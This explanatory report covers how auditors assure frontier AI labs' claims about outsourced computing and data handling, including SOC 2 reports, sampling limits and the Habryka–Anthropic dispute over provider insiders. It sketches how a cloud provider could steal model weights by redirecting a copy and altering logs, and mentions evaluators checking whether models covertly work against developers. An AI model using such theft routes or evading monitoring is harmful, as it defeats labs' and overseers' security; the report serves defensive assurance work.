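# Third-party assurance of frontier AI labs' outsourced computing and data handling

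## Who runs a frontier lab's computers and handles its data

Frontier AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them train and run their models at least partly on machines that other companies own, and they send data to outside firms for labeling, storage and testing. This outsourcing complicates third-party assurance, in which an independent auditor checks a company's claims so that other people can rely on them. If a lab claims that its models are safe from theft, the truth of that claim depends partly on what happens in a data center that the lab does not run and that its auditor may have no right to enter. The auditor must then rely on a report or letter that someone else wrote.

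A provider, called a "service organization" in accounting standards, is a company that runs computing or handles data for the lab. The relying auditor is the auditor who reports on the lab and uses another party's report about a provider's systems.

### Clouds, buildings and chips

AI labs rent computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose machines run the jobs the labs specify. According to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, the cloud company may also store the training data and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that give anyone who copies them the model itself. It may run the logging service that would show an intrusion and the system that controls which people and programs can access what. An auditor checking whether an outsider accessed the weights therefore needs, in part, the cloud company's records about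 itself. Public sources are a poor substitute for those records because, as the Atlantic Council notes, cloud companies do not comprehensively disclose flaws that they can fix without any action by the customer.

Specialist GPU clouds, such as Lambda and Nscale, are mostly younger firms that mainly rent out GPUs, the processors that do much of the calculation in AI. The Atlantic Council warns that newer AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of big cloud providers, and that labs short of computing power may put quick access ahead of security requirements.

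A separate company often runs the data center, supplying the site, electricity and day-to-day operations. Its staff may be able to physically reach a machine without having a password for it. Anthropic is making more use of this arrangement. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, outside partners provide property, power and data center operations while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

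All of these depend on the chip maker, which designs the processors and much of the software that lets programs use them. Nvidia and AMD sell GPUs, while Google has its own chips, called TPUs, which Broadcom helps design. A fault in the chips or their software can affect every provider at once. In July 2025 researchers at the security firm Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that allowed a "container escape", in which a program breaks out of the compartment meant to separate it from everything else on the machine. The Atlantic Council points out that a flaw in such a widely used library affects customers whichever cloud they rent from.

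### How far the labs depend on other companies' machines

Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before a planned public share sale, shows in unusual detail how much the lab depends on its computing suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the computing deals named in the filing at roughly $800 billion through 2036, a total that mixes guaranteed minimums with upper limits and estimates. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave either deal only if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. A lab on those terms has little leverage over a cloud company that turns an auditor away, unless the contract makes the refusal a breach.

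The arrangement with SpaceX is looser, and more awkward because SpaceX also owns xAI, a rival lab. In May 2026 Anthropic signed for the full capacity of Colossus 1, a computing cluster in Memphis, and soon added capacity at its successor, Colossus 2. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By October the agreements had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. SpaceX said in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity there to Anthropic.

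Rivalry of this kind is common among the big suppliers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic said in an earlier draft of the prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were at once its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. This explains why a lab's customers, or a government, might want more than a supplier's word that it cannot look at the lab's weights, though it is not evidence that any supplier has done so.

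OpenAI is in a similar position. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) listed OpenAI's five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, along with its agreements with AMD for six gigawatts of computing power and with Nvidia for ten. In September 2026, CNA described OpenAI's Stargate project as a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

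These contracts do not show which supplier holds what, so an outsider could not use them to tell whose machines held a particular model's weights in a particular week. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its own software spreads jobs across chips from several makers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, which are the more sensitive work. The relying auditor has to find out from the lab which supplier holds what before deciding which provider's report to ask for.

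### Who handles the data

Labs get data from licensors, who sell the right to train on material they own, such as news archives or image collections. Labs also send data to annotation vendors, which hire people to write, label and grade training examples. These vendors need to see the lab's tasks and sometimes the answers of models it has not released. Mercor, one of these vendors, has had a breach. Annotators work in tools made by software suppliers, and a tool that runs on its supplier's servers may keep a copy of everything typed into it. Storage hosts hold files and backups for any of these companies.

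Operators of outside test environments are a newer group. They build simulated networks and tasks where labs test how their models behave, and a mistake in the set-up can turn a test into a real incident. A headline accompanying ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular.

It is harder to map who handles a lab's data than who runs its computers, because the data work is spread over many small contracts and individual people. Anthropic's *independent contractor agreement* has consultants supply their own equipment, so a lab's material can end up on a laptop that the lab didn't buy and doesn't manage. Data can also be exposed without an attack. In January 2024, according to SC Magazine's *Data exposure confirmed by Anthropic*, the company disclosed that a contractor had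 mistakenly sent a third party a file with some customers' account names and details of what they owed. Anthropic called it an isolated error and said that nobody had broken into its systems. An auditor who had examined only those systems could not have foreseen the error.

### An invented example

Suppose that a lab, L, trains its models on a cluster that it leases from a cloud company, C. The cluster stands in a building that another company, B, operates. L also sends tasks to an annotation vendor, V, whose workers do them in a software tool from a supplier, T. L makes two promises to its customers:

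- Nobody at C can read L's model weights.
- V deletes task data within 30 days.

L has contracts with C and V, but it may have none with B or T and may not know about T. Yet someone at B might be able to open the cabinet that holds L's machines, and T might keep copies of the task data after V has erased its own. L has hired an auditor to report on both promises. The auditor can question L's staff and read L's files, but nearly everything else it can examine depends on what C and V are willing to show.

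### What an audit is

An audit starts from a claim, such as the promise that V deletes task data within 30 days. The auditor needs criteria for judging it that specify whether the 30 days start when V receives a task or when the task finishes, and whether backups count. The auditor then gathers evidence, which might include V's deletion records and a search for old tasks that should be gone. Much of the evidence usually concerns controls, the measures meant to keep the claim true. If V runs a nightly program that erases expired files, the auditor can test whether the program works and whether anyone can switch it off, which takes far less effort than following every file.

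The auditor usually gives a conclusion at one of two levels of assurance. At the higher level, reasonable assurance, the auditor states positively that V deleted the data in line with the criteria. Limited assurance rests on less work, and the auditor says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that V had failed to do so. Neither level is a stated probability, so "reasonable" does not mean 95 percent certain.

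If L's auditor asks V for proof, V might send one of several superficially similar documents. The most informative is an assurance report, in which an independent firm, called the provider's auditor, gives a signed opinion on whether V met stated criteria and describes the work it did to reach that opinion. One example is the SOC 2 report, a US accountants' format for reporting on a provider's controls.

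A certificate is much shorter. A certification body issues it after finding that an organization meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security. The certificate usually gives the scope and an expiry date, but not the tests performed or the faults found. V could hold a valid certificate for its security management even if the certification body never checked the 30-day rule.

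For a report on agreed procedures, an accountant carries out steps that the client settled on beforehand and reports the results. For example, the accountant might pick 50 tasks at random and look for them in V's database on day 31. If the accountant finds none of them, he or she reports that result without drawing a conclusion from it. The reader has to decide whether 50 tasks were enough and whether the database was the right place to look.

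Finally, V might write that it deletes everything on time. That is a management representation, a company's own statement about itself, which no independent party has tested. Auditors do collect such statements, but as a supplement to other evidence. The document most likely to mislead is the assurance letter, a short signed statement offered in place of a full report. A letter that V's sales department signed without any testing can look the same as one that an audit firm signed after months of testing.

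These distinctions come from accounting and certification. They bind accountants who sign reports under the accounting standards, even reports on AI safety, but not research organizations that evaluate models, which can only apply them by analogy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a counterpart for the labs, in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper grades such audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust, and places the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level.

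### What outside assessors can see now

Evaluators' access to the labs has widened since then. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, and ITPro described their work. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments, one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and one of monitoring, centered on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyze models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the assignment, the evaluators can see saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

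In September, Anthropic announced an embedded team from the consulting firm Accenture, with access like that of employees. Access elsewhere is more limited. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although a voluntary standard among evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary.

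OpenAI tied its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The signatories promised internal controls over their models, an internal team to check the controls, assessments by "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a board committee to oversee all this. In early December they agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The accord also does not define who counts as qualified or independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain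 from stricter rules, but the accord does allow this variation, since it specifies no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

Neither development covers the labs' suppliers. Everything on OpenAI's list of access belongs to OpenAI, and none of the four assignments covers a cloud company, a data center or an annotation vendor. The accord's commitments, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models" and concern each company's own models and controls. Google, Nvidia and SpaceX supply other labs, but their commitments cover the models they build, not the capacity and chips they sell. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting. They did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple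 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

An evaluator with the same access at L could read the code that encrypts the weights and ask L's engineers who holds the keys. But C would still hold the list of its employees with administrator rights over the cluster, and V would still hold its own backups.

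## Turning a promise about safety or security into conditions that can be checked

Two competent auditors could test L's promise that nobody at C can read its model weights and reach opposite conclusions. They might differ on whether "nobody" includes an executive who could order C's engineers to help, or whether "model weights" includes the copies that L saves during training as well as the finished model. They could also disagree about whether L had broken its promise if a C engineer had the power to read the weights in March but never used it.

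To avoid this, L and its auditor first agree on a stated condition, a specific requirement for the later reports to confirm. For a promise about secrecy, the condition must specify the asset, its location, the attacker, the period, and the result that would count as a failure. A report can confirm nothing outside those terms. For example, if C's auditor tested whether C's engineers could read the weights of one model at one site between January and June, L's auditor would learn nothing from the report about C's executives, L's other models, or July.

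Labs sometimes set themselves goals in roughly this form. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 1, 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties the company ran between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic judged the result itself, but an outsider with both sets of findings could repeat the comparison.

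A promise to prevent the theft of model weights is harder to turn into a checkable condition because no system is secure against every attacker. The condition has to specify which attackers the system should stop, and most of the relevant standards and laws do this differently.

### Standards, laws and company policies

The usual scale for describing attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the kind of attack that a system could probably withstand.

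| Level | Attacker the system should probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
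| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also recommends measures for each level, such as limits on how many people can reach the weights. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a lab has put these measures in place, but will find it much harder to confirm that ten professionals with a million dollars would fail to steal the weights. An auditor who signs a statement that a lab "meets SL3" should say which of these they tested. A lab is bound by the levels only if it adopts them or a contract requires them. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend specific RAND levels for models that reach specific capabilities.

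The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Under the code's measures for protecting model weights, a company should keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and admit only necessary staff to the data center, with regular inspections. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. An auditor can test these measures more easily than a RAND level, because a single copy of the weights missing from the register is a clear failure.

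California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by internal or external parties. It must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. But the state sets no required level of security, so an auditor has to check the developer against its own framework, and a vague framework leaves little to test. The reference to both internal and external parties is useful, though, because it covers a cloud company's employees whichever way they are classified.

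The code and the law apply to companies that develop models. They give C and B no duties as L's suppliers, and they don't specify when L's auditor should rely on a report from C.

The remaining promises come from the labs' own policies. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. An auditor has to establish which document contains the promise, because a lab could comply with its voluntary policy while violating its legal framework, or the reverse. Anthropic, for example, handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, as it explains in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026.

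### What Anthropic promised in 2025

In late 2025 Anthropic and one of its critics disagreed in public about whether the company was keeping a promise about its model weights. They agreed on most of the wording and on where the weights were, but disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff counted as "insiders."

The promise came from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution and had not determined that the model needed it.

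The ASL-3 security standard, quoted in full in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), committed the company to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights." It covered attacks by politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs using broad, untargeted techniques. State programs aimed specifically at Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten other groups with state-level resources that could develop new attacks using unknown software flaws.

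A footnote on the words "internal employees" then narrowed the promise. Anthropic promised to defend against "basic" insiders, who had no access to systems that process model weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who had standing access to such systems or could ask for temporary access. The footnote did not define "insider" itself.

Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment." In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic wrote that partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, approval before access and protections against insider threats. The report did not name the partners or give results of any tests on them.

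The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new. Until May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders," meaning roughly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded every insider with access to the relevant systems, in the same month that ASL-3 first applied to a model. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" on its page about the policy's history. According to the changelog, the biological and chemical threats that ASL-3 addressed involved many people using a model without safeguards, and Anthropic thought jailbreaks were a more likely route to this than theft. Anthropic also thought that the few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much.

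### Habryka's argument and Anthropic's replies

In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that model weights can be no more secure than the computing provider that holds them. He also argued that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams made no exception for teams at its own providers.

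Habryka argued that Claude's weights were probably in a large number of ordinary data centers, because Amazon and Google offered Claude in many of their cloud regions and Microsoft had just announced that it would too. He doubted that Anthropic had cameras or trustworthy access logs there. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could alter a log or direct a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choosing. With physical access to that machine, the team could copy the weights from its memory, where they are normally in readable form while the model runs.

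Habryka inferred all this from public information, without inspecting any provider's machines. His best supporting evidence was Anthropic's paper on how to protect models on other companies' hardware. Most of those protections were not standard practice in data centers, and he took the paper as a hint that Anthropic's own suppliers had not fully adopted them. That is plausible, but a company might also publish such a paper after persuading its suppliers to comply. He complained that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised, though he didn't think the arrangement itself was especially reckless.

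Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had extended its ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply was a management representation, and it did not settle the dispute over whether ASL-3 covered theft ordered by a cloud executive. If it did not, Anthropic could apply ASL-3 in every data center and still not prevent such a theft.

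Habryka therefore narrowed his question and asked whether Clinton was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with the backing of its top executives. If so, Habryka would accept that Anthropic was meeting its commitment, although he remained skeptical on Clinton's word alone. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May amendment on sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who later led development of version 3 of the policy, also argued, as a separate point from Clinton's, that the amendment put this kind of theft out of scope.

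Anthropic thus never said publicly that it could stop such a theft. It said that it had not promised to.

### Two readings of "insider"

Habryka is right only if "insider" means someone who works for Anthropic, perhaps including its contractors. An Amazon executive would then be an outsider, and people who stole weights on that executive's orders would be a corporate espionage team, which Anthropic had promised to withstand. Anthropic's defense holds only if "insider" also includes people at a provider who have access to the machines. The executive would then be an insider, and because the promise excludes insiders, Anthropic would have kept it even if the theft would succeed.

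The wording supports Habryka's narrower reading. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees," and the changelog's justification for the amendment refers to the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Habryka also pointed out that the wider reading would, oddly, let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to the chief executive of a rival company in exchange for a promise not to use them, and count the recipient as an insider.

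Karnofsky's reading had some support too. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that he thought was closer to his reading. He also argued that people with authorized access pose similar security problems whoever employs them. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic required partners to protect against insider threats, so it had at least considered that a partner's staff could be insiders of some kind. But requiring Amazon to guard against its own rogue employees doesn't settle whether Anthropic promised to protect against Amazon itself.

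A second disagreement was about the meaning of "access". Habryka estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka replied that the footnote concerned access to *systems that process* weights, which is a much easier condition to meet because a data center executive can walk up to such a machine without permission to read what is on it.

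Karnofsky's answer is hard to reconcile with the exclusion he was defending. If only people authorized to use the weights count as sophisticated insiders, then an executive without that authorization is among the attackers Anthropic promised to stop. To exclude the executive, Anthropic would have to read both "insider" and "access" broadly.

Karnofsky did not believe that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was no more capable than it was then. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 percent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Karnofsky's main concern at this level of capability was terrorists, alone or in small groups, and he said that theft by a cloud company would add little to that danger. This is a sensible reason to leave cloud companies out of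 the promise. Habryka agreed that it was reasonable, but thought the policy did not communicate it. He preferred an explicit exception for major computing providers.

The choice of reading would have decided the result of an audit. Habryka's reading would have required the auditor to get evidence from inside Amazon, Google and Microsoft about what their own executives could do. That evidence would have been irrelevant under Anthropic's reading.

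### What version 3 changed

During the exchange, Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising the next version of the policy. He also thought including so much specific detail had probably been a mistake. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed much of that detail.

In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The specifics may change as long as the measures remain at least as robust. The body of the policy no longer contains the list of attackers that ASL-3 must withstand, the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders, or the clause on third-party environments. An auditor can still ask whether a control from 2025 exists and whether its replacement is as good. Without that list, however, the auditor can't tell from the current policy whether those controls have to stop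 a cloud company's executives.

For more capable models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it does not commit to doing so alone. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic has weakened its commitments on future security without lowering any protection already in place. Under an exception in the recommendation, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This exception bears directly on Habryka's complaint. If Google and Amazon joined such a regime, Anthropic could openly leave them off its list of attackers, without stretching the word "insider" as it had to in 2025.

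More of the detail now belongs in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. When Anthropic describes a protection there, it commits to either keep following that description or track and report noteworthy changes. An auditor who relies on a Risk Report therefore has to cite it by date, since the next one may describe different protections. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not outcomes. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its account of weight security on time without testing whether anyone could steal the weights.

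Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic still makes a promise that can be audited. Williams and Freund count the pledge to maintain ASL-3 as an explicit commitment that does not depend on what competitors do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. Williams and Freund's reading is workable for a fixed period, because an auditor can hold the company to the version then in force. Mowshowitz's warning matters more over several years, because a lab that changes the condition can pass every audit while its security gets worse.

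According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The aim is to make the weights harder for hackers to steal. Before relying on the clusters, an auditor would need to know whether "hackers" includes the staff of the companies that supply the machines and the building.

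### L's promise as testable statements

L can avoid the argument about insiders by stating who counts as one. The attacker is anyone who works for C or B, including contractors and executives, whether acting alone or on a superior's orders. The asset is every copy of one model's weights, including copies saved during training. The place is the leased cluster and C's storage, and the period is January 1 to June 30, 2027. Within those limits, L can turn the promise that nobody at C can read the weights into five statements.

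| Responsible | Statement | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| L | L keeps a complete register of the copies and of the machines and storage that hold them. | The auditor finds one copy that is not on the register. |
| L | L encrypts every copy before it reaches C's storage, and releases the key only to machines it has approved. | C's storage holds one readable copy, or L's system releases one key to another machine. |
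| C | C runs L's jobs only on the approved machines. | C runs one job on any other machine. |
| C | Nobody at C can log in to those machines or copy their memory while L's jobs run. | A tester working with C's own administrators recovers any part of a dummy file from memory. |
| B | B opens the cabinets that hold the machines only for work that L approved in advance. | B's door records show one opening without a matching approval. |

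The second and third statements address the tactic Habryka described, in which a provider directs a new copy of the model to a machine of its choosing. L needs a way to recognize an approved machine before releasing the key. One candidate is remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of the software it is running. The fourth statement concerns what people at C are able to do, so the case of the engineer who could have read the weights in March but didn't counts as a failure. The tester works with C's administrators because an executive who wanted the weights could order them to help.

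None of the five statements covers L's own staff. An employee of L who emailed the weights to a friend at C would break the promise without causing any of the failures involving C or B, so L needs a separate condition for its staff. The register is also limited, because an auditor can search the places where copies should be and look for signs of copying elsewhere, but cannot search everywhere. Finding no stray copy is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

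L's auditor can test much of the first two statements at L. For the other three, nearly all the evidence is at C and B, and each company could alter its own records. B's statement is the simplest to write but perhaps the hardest for L to enforce, because L may have no contract with B. C would have to put the duty into its contract with B, and L's auditor would see the door records only if C or B agreed to hand them over.

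## How a provider's assurance report is made and what it says

L's auditor asks C to show that nobody at C can log in to the machines while they are running L's jobs. C might allow a visit, but it is more likely to send the SOC 2 report it gives all its customers, signed by an accounting firm that may never have heard of L.

SOC 2 descends from SAS 70, a report that US accountants introduced in the 1990s, and many kinds of vendors now need a SOC 2 report to win business. Eric Ratcliffe, a partner at the audit firm 360 Advanced, said in *We Get Privacy* that even his own firm hires a competitor to audit it every year. Suppose C's report is a Type 2 report, which covers how controls worked over a period, and covers the period in L's promise, January 1 to June 30, 2027.

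### What C decides before the testing starts

C's management first writes a description of the system. It covers the services C sells, the machines, software, people and procedures behind them, C's main commitments to customers, and any serious incidents. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants that owns the SOC 2 format, publishes criteria for these descriptions, but C decides what the system includes. If C describes its public cloud and leaves out the cluster it leases to L, its auditor can examine everything in the description without seeing the machines L uses.

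C also chooses what the report covers. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026) explains that every SOC 2 examination covers security, and that a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy depending on its services and its customers' needs. L would want confidentiality included because it has promised to keep something secret.

For each of these categories, the AICPA sets general aims called the trust services criteria. One of them requires a company, roughly, to restrict access to the information it has to protect. C writes its own controls to meet that aim. Under each criterion, the AICPA also lists "points of focus" for the company to consider, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address all of them. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls meet the criterion overall. One cloud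 company could therefore satisfy the criterion by making administrators ask a manager for access, and another by removing administrator access altogether. Both could get a clean report, but only the second company's control would help L much.

Many of the criteria concern how a company is run rather than its machines. According to Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, the AICPA based the criteria on a general framework for running a company from COSO, an American group. That framework starts with ethics, governance and organizational culture. A long SOC 2 report may contain only a few pages of tests relevant to L's promise.

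Finally, C's management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were well designed and worked. This assertion is management's own claim, even though it appears in the same document as the auditor's opinion.

### Tests and exceptions

C's auditor can test a control by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records, or repeating the control independently. Questions alone are weak evidence, because an employee may describe the official procedure without following it. In a Type 2 examination the auditor also needs evidence from across the six months, so a single visit in June is not enough. Part of the resulting table might look like this invented example:

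| C's control | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves each new administrator account before C creates it. | Compared 25 randomly chosen accounts with the approval records | One exception: C created an account two days before the approval. |
| C removes an employee's access within a day of the employee leaving. | Compared 25 randomly chosen departures with the access records | No exceptions |
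| The login system rejects administrators who do not have a hardware key. | Inspected the setting and tried to log in without a key | No exceptions |

An exception is a case in which the control did not work as C described. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its auditing interpretation *AI 18* requires the provider's auditor to list the relevant exceptions, even if the control achieved its purpose overall, and to give the sample size and the number and nature of the exceptions. These rules apply to reports on controls that affect customers' financial statements. SOC 2 examinations follow the AICPA's attestation standards, so L's auditor can use the PCAOB's rules only as a guide to what a good report contains.

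The late approval in the first row might be harmless, or it might have given someone two days of unauthorized access to L's machines. L's auditor would need to know what the account could reach and whether anyone used it. C may explain this at the end of the report, in a section for other information from management. C's auditor does not test that section, and the PCAOB has a model paragraph in which the auditor states that they give no opinion on it.

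The same guidance does not require the auditor to report a weakness that could cause trouble only after the period ends. The PCAOB's example is a company that processes data correctly but has no adequate disaster recovery plan. If V's deletion program worked until June 30 but was bound to fail when V moved to new storage in August, an auditor following the guidance could know about the problem and leave it out of the report.

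### The opinion

The report usually opens with the opinion, in which the auditor says whether C described its system fairly, whether the controls were suitably designed, and whether they worked throughout the period. The auditor can give four kinds of opinion.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example at C |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor found no material problem. | One manager approved an account late. |
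| Qualified | There is a material problem, but it is confined to part of the system. | At one site, former employees kept their access for two months. |
| Adverse | Material problems are so widespread that the system as a whole did not meet the criteria. | Administrators everywhere shared passwords, so nobody can tell who did what. |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could hide material and widespread problems. | C lost most of its access logs. |

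An auditor's opinion on C may be qualified because of a problem that doesn't affect L, such as one at a site L does not use, or unqualified despite a failure that matters a great deal to L. A problem is "material" if it could affect the decisions of the report's readers, and C's auditor has to consider all of C's customers together. One improper administrator login among millions may be immaterial to them as a group, but it breaks L's promise if the administrator read the weights. Because one report may serve many auditors, *AS 2601*, the PCAOB's standard on relying on such reports in financial audits, tells each of them to check whether the specific tests and results are relevant to their own audit.

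The type of opinion can also depend on what C discloses about its own suppliers. In financial reporting, the PCAOB says that hiding an important subcontractor may lead to a qualified or adverse opinion on the description, though a provider can disclose the subcontractor and still leave the subcontractor's controls out of the examination.

### What a clean sample proves

C's auditor found no exceptions among the 25 departures in the second row. That doesn't show that C always removed access on time. Suppose that C failed in a fraction *p* of all departures. If the auditor picks 25 at random from a large number, the chance that all 25 are clean is (1 − *p*)^25. To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

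*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

C could therefore have failed in up to about 11 percent of cases. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of 25 with no failures would turn up less than 5 percent of the time, which is what "95 percent confidence" means here. The 11 percent is an upper limit rather than a likely rate, and the true rate could well be zero.

| Items tested | Exceptions found | Highest plausible failure rate at 95 percent confidence |
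|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The number of failures behind these percentages depends on the total number of items. If C had 100,000 administrator logins in six months, more than 11,000 of them could have broken the rules and a clean sample of 25 would still be unsurprising. But if only 30 employees left C and the auditor checked 25 of them, a clean result rules out more than one failure at the same level of confidence. L's auditor may be unable to tell which situation applies, because the PCAOB's guidance requires the provider's auditor to state whether the tests covered a sample or every item, but not to give the total.

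The calculation also assumes that the auditor drew the sample from a complete list and could recognize a failure. In the theft Habryka described, a cloud executive has someone alter a log to hide the copying. A random sample from that log would show no sign of the copying, however large the sample was.

Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If one login in a thousand was improper, a sample of 25 would include an improper one only about 2.5 percent of the time. That may be good enough for late paperwork, where an occasional lapse does little damage, but an attacker needs to copy the weights only once. The third row of the table is more useful to L than the first two because the auditor tried to do what the control should prevent. L's own condition, in which a tester tries to recover a dummy file with help from C's administrators, applies the same idea to the weights. L's auditor would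 still want to know whether C could switch the protection off between tests.

### How other reports and certificates compare

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a provider's controls on a single date. The accountant can get much of the information for this kind of report by talking to staff and reading documents, as the PCAOB notes in its rules for the equivalent financial report. Those rules let an auditor use that financial report to understand a provider's controls, but not as evidence that they work. A Type 1 report on C dated June 30 could show that C had a sensible rule about administrator accounts that day, but not that anyone had followed it in March.

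Other common documents differ in their subject as well as their depth.

| Document | Subject | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Security, and any other chosen categories, on one date | The opinion, system description and controls |
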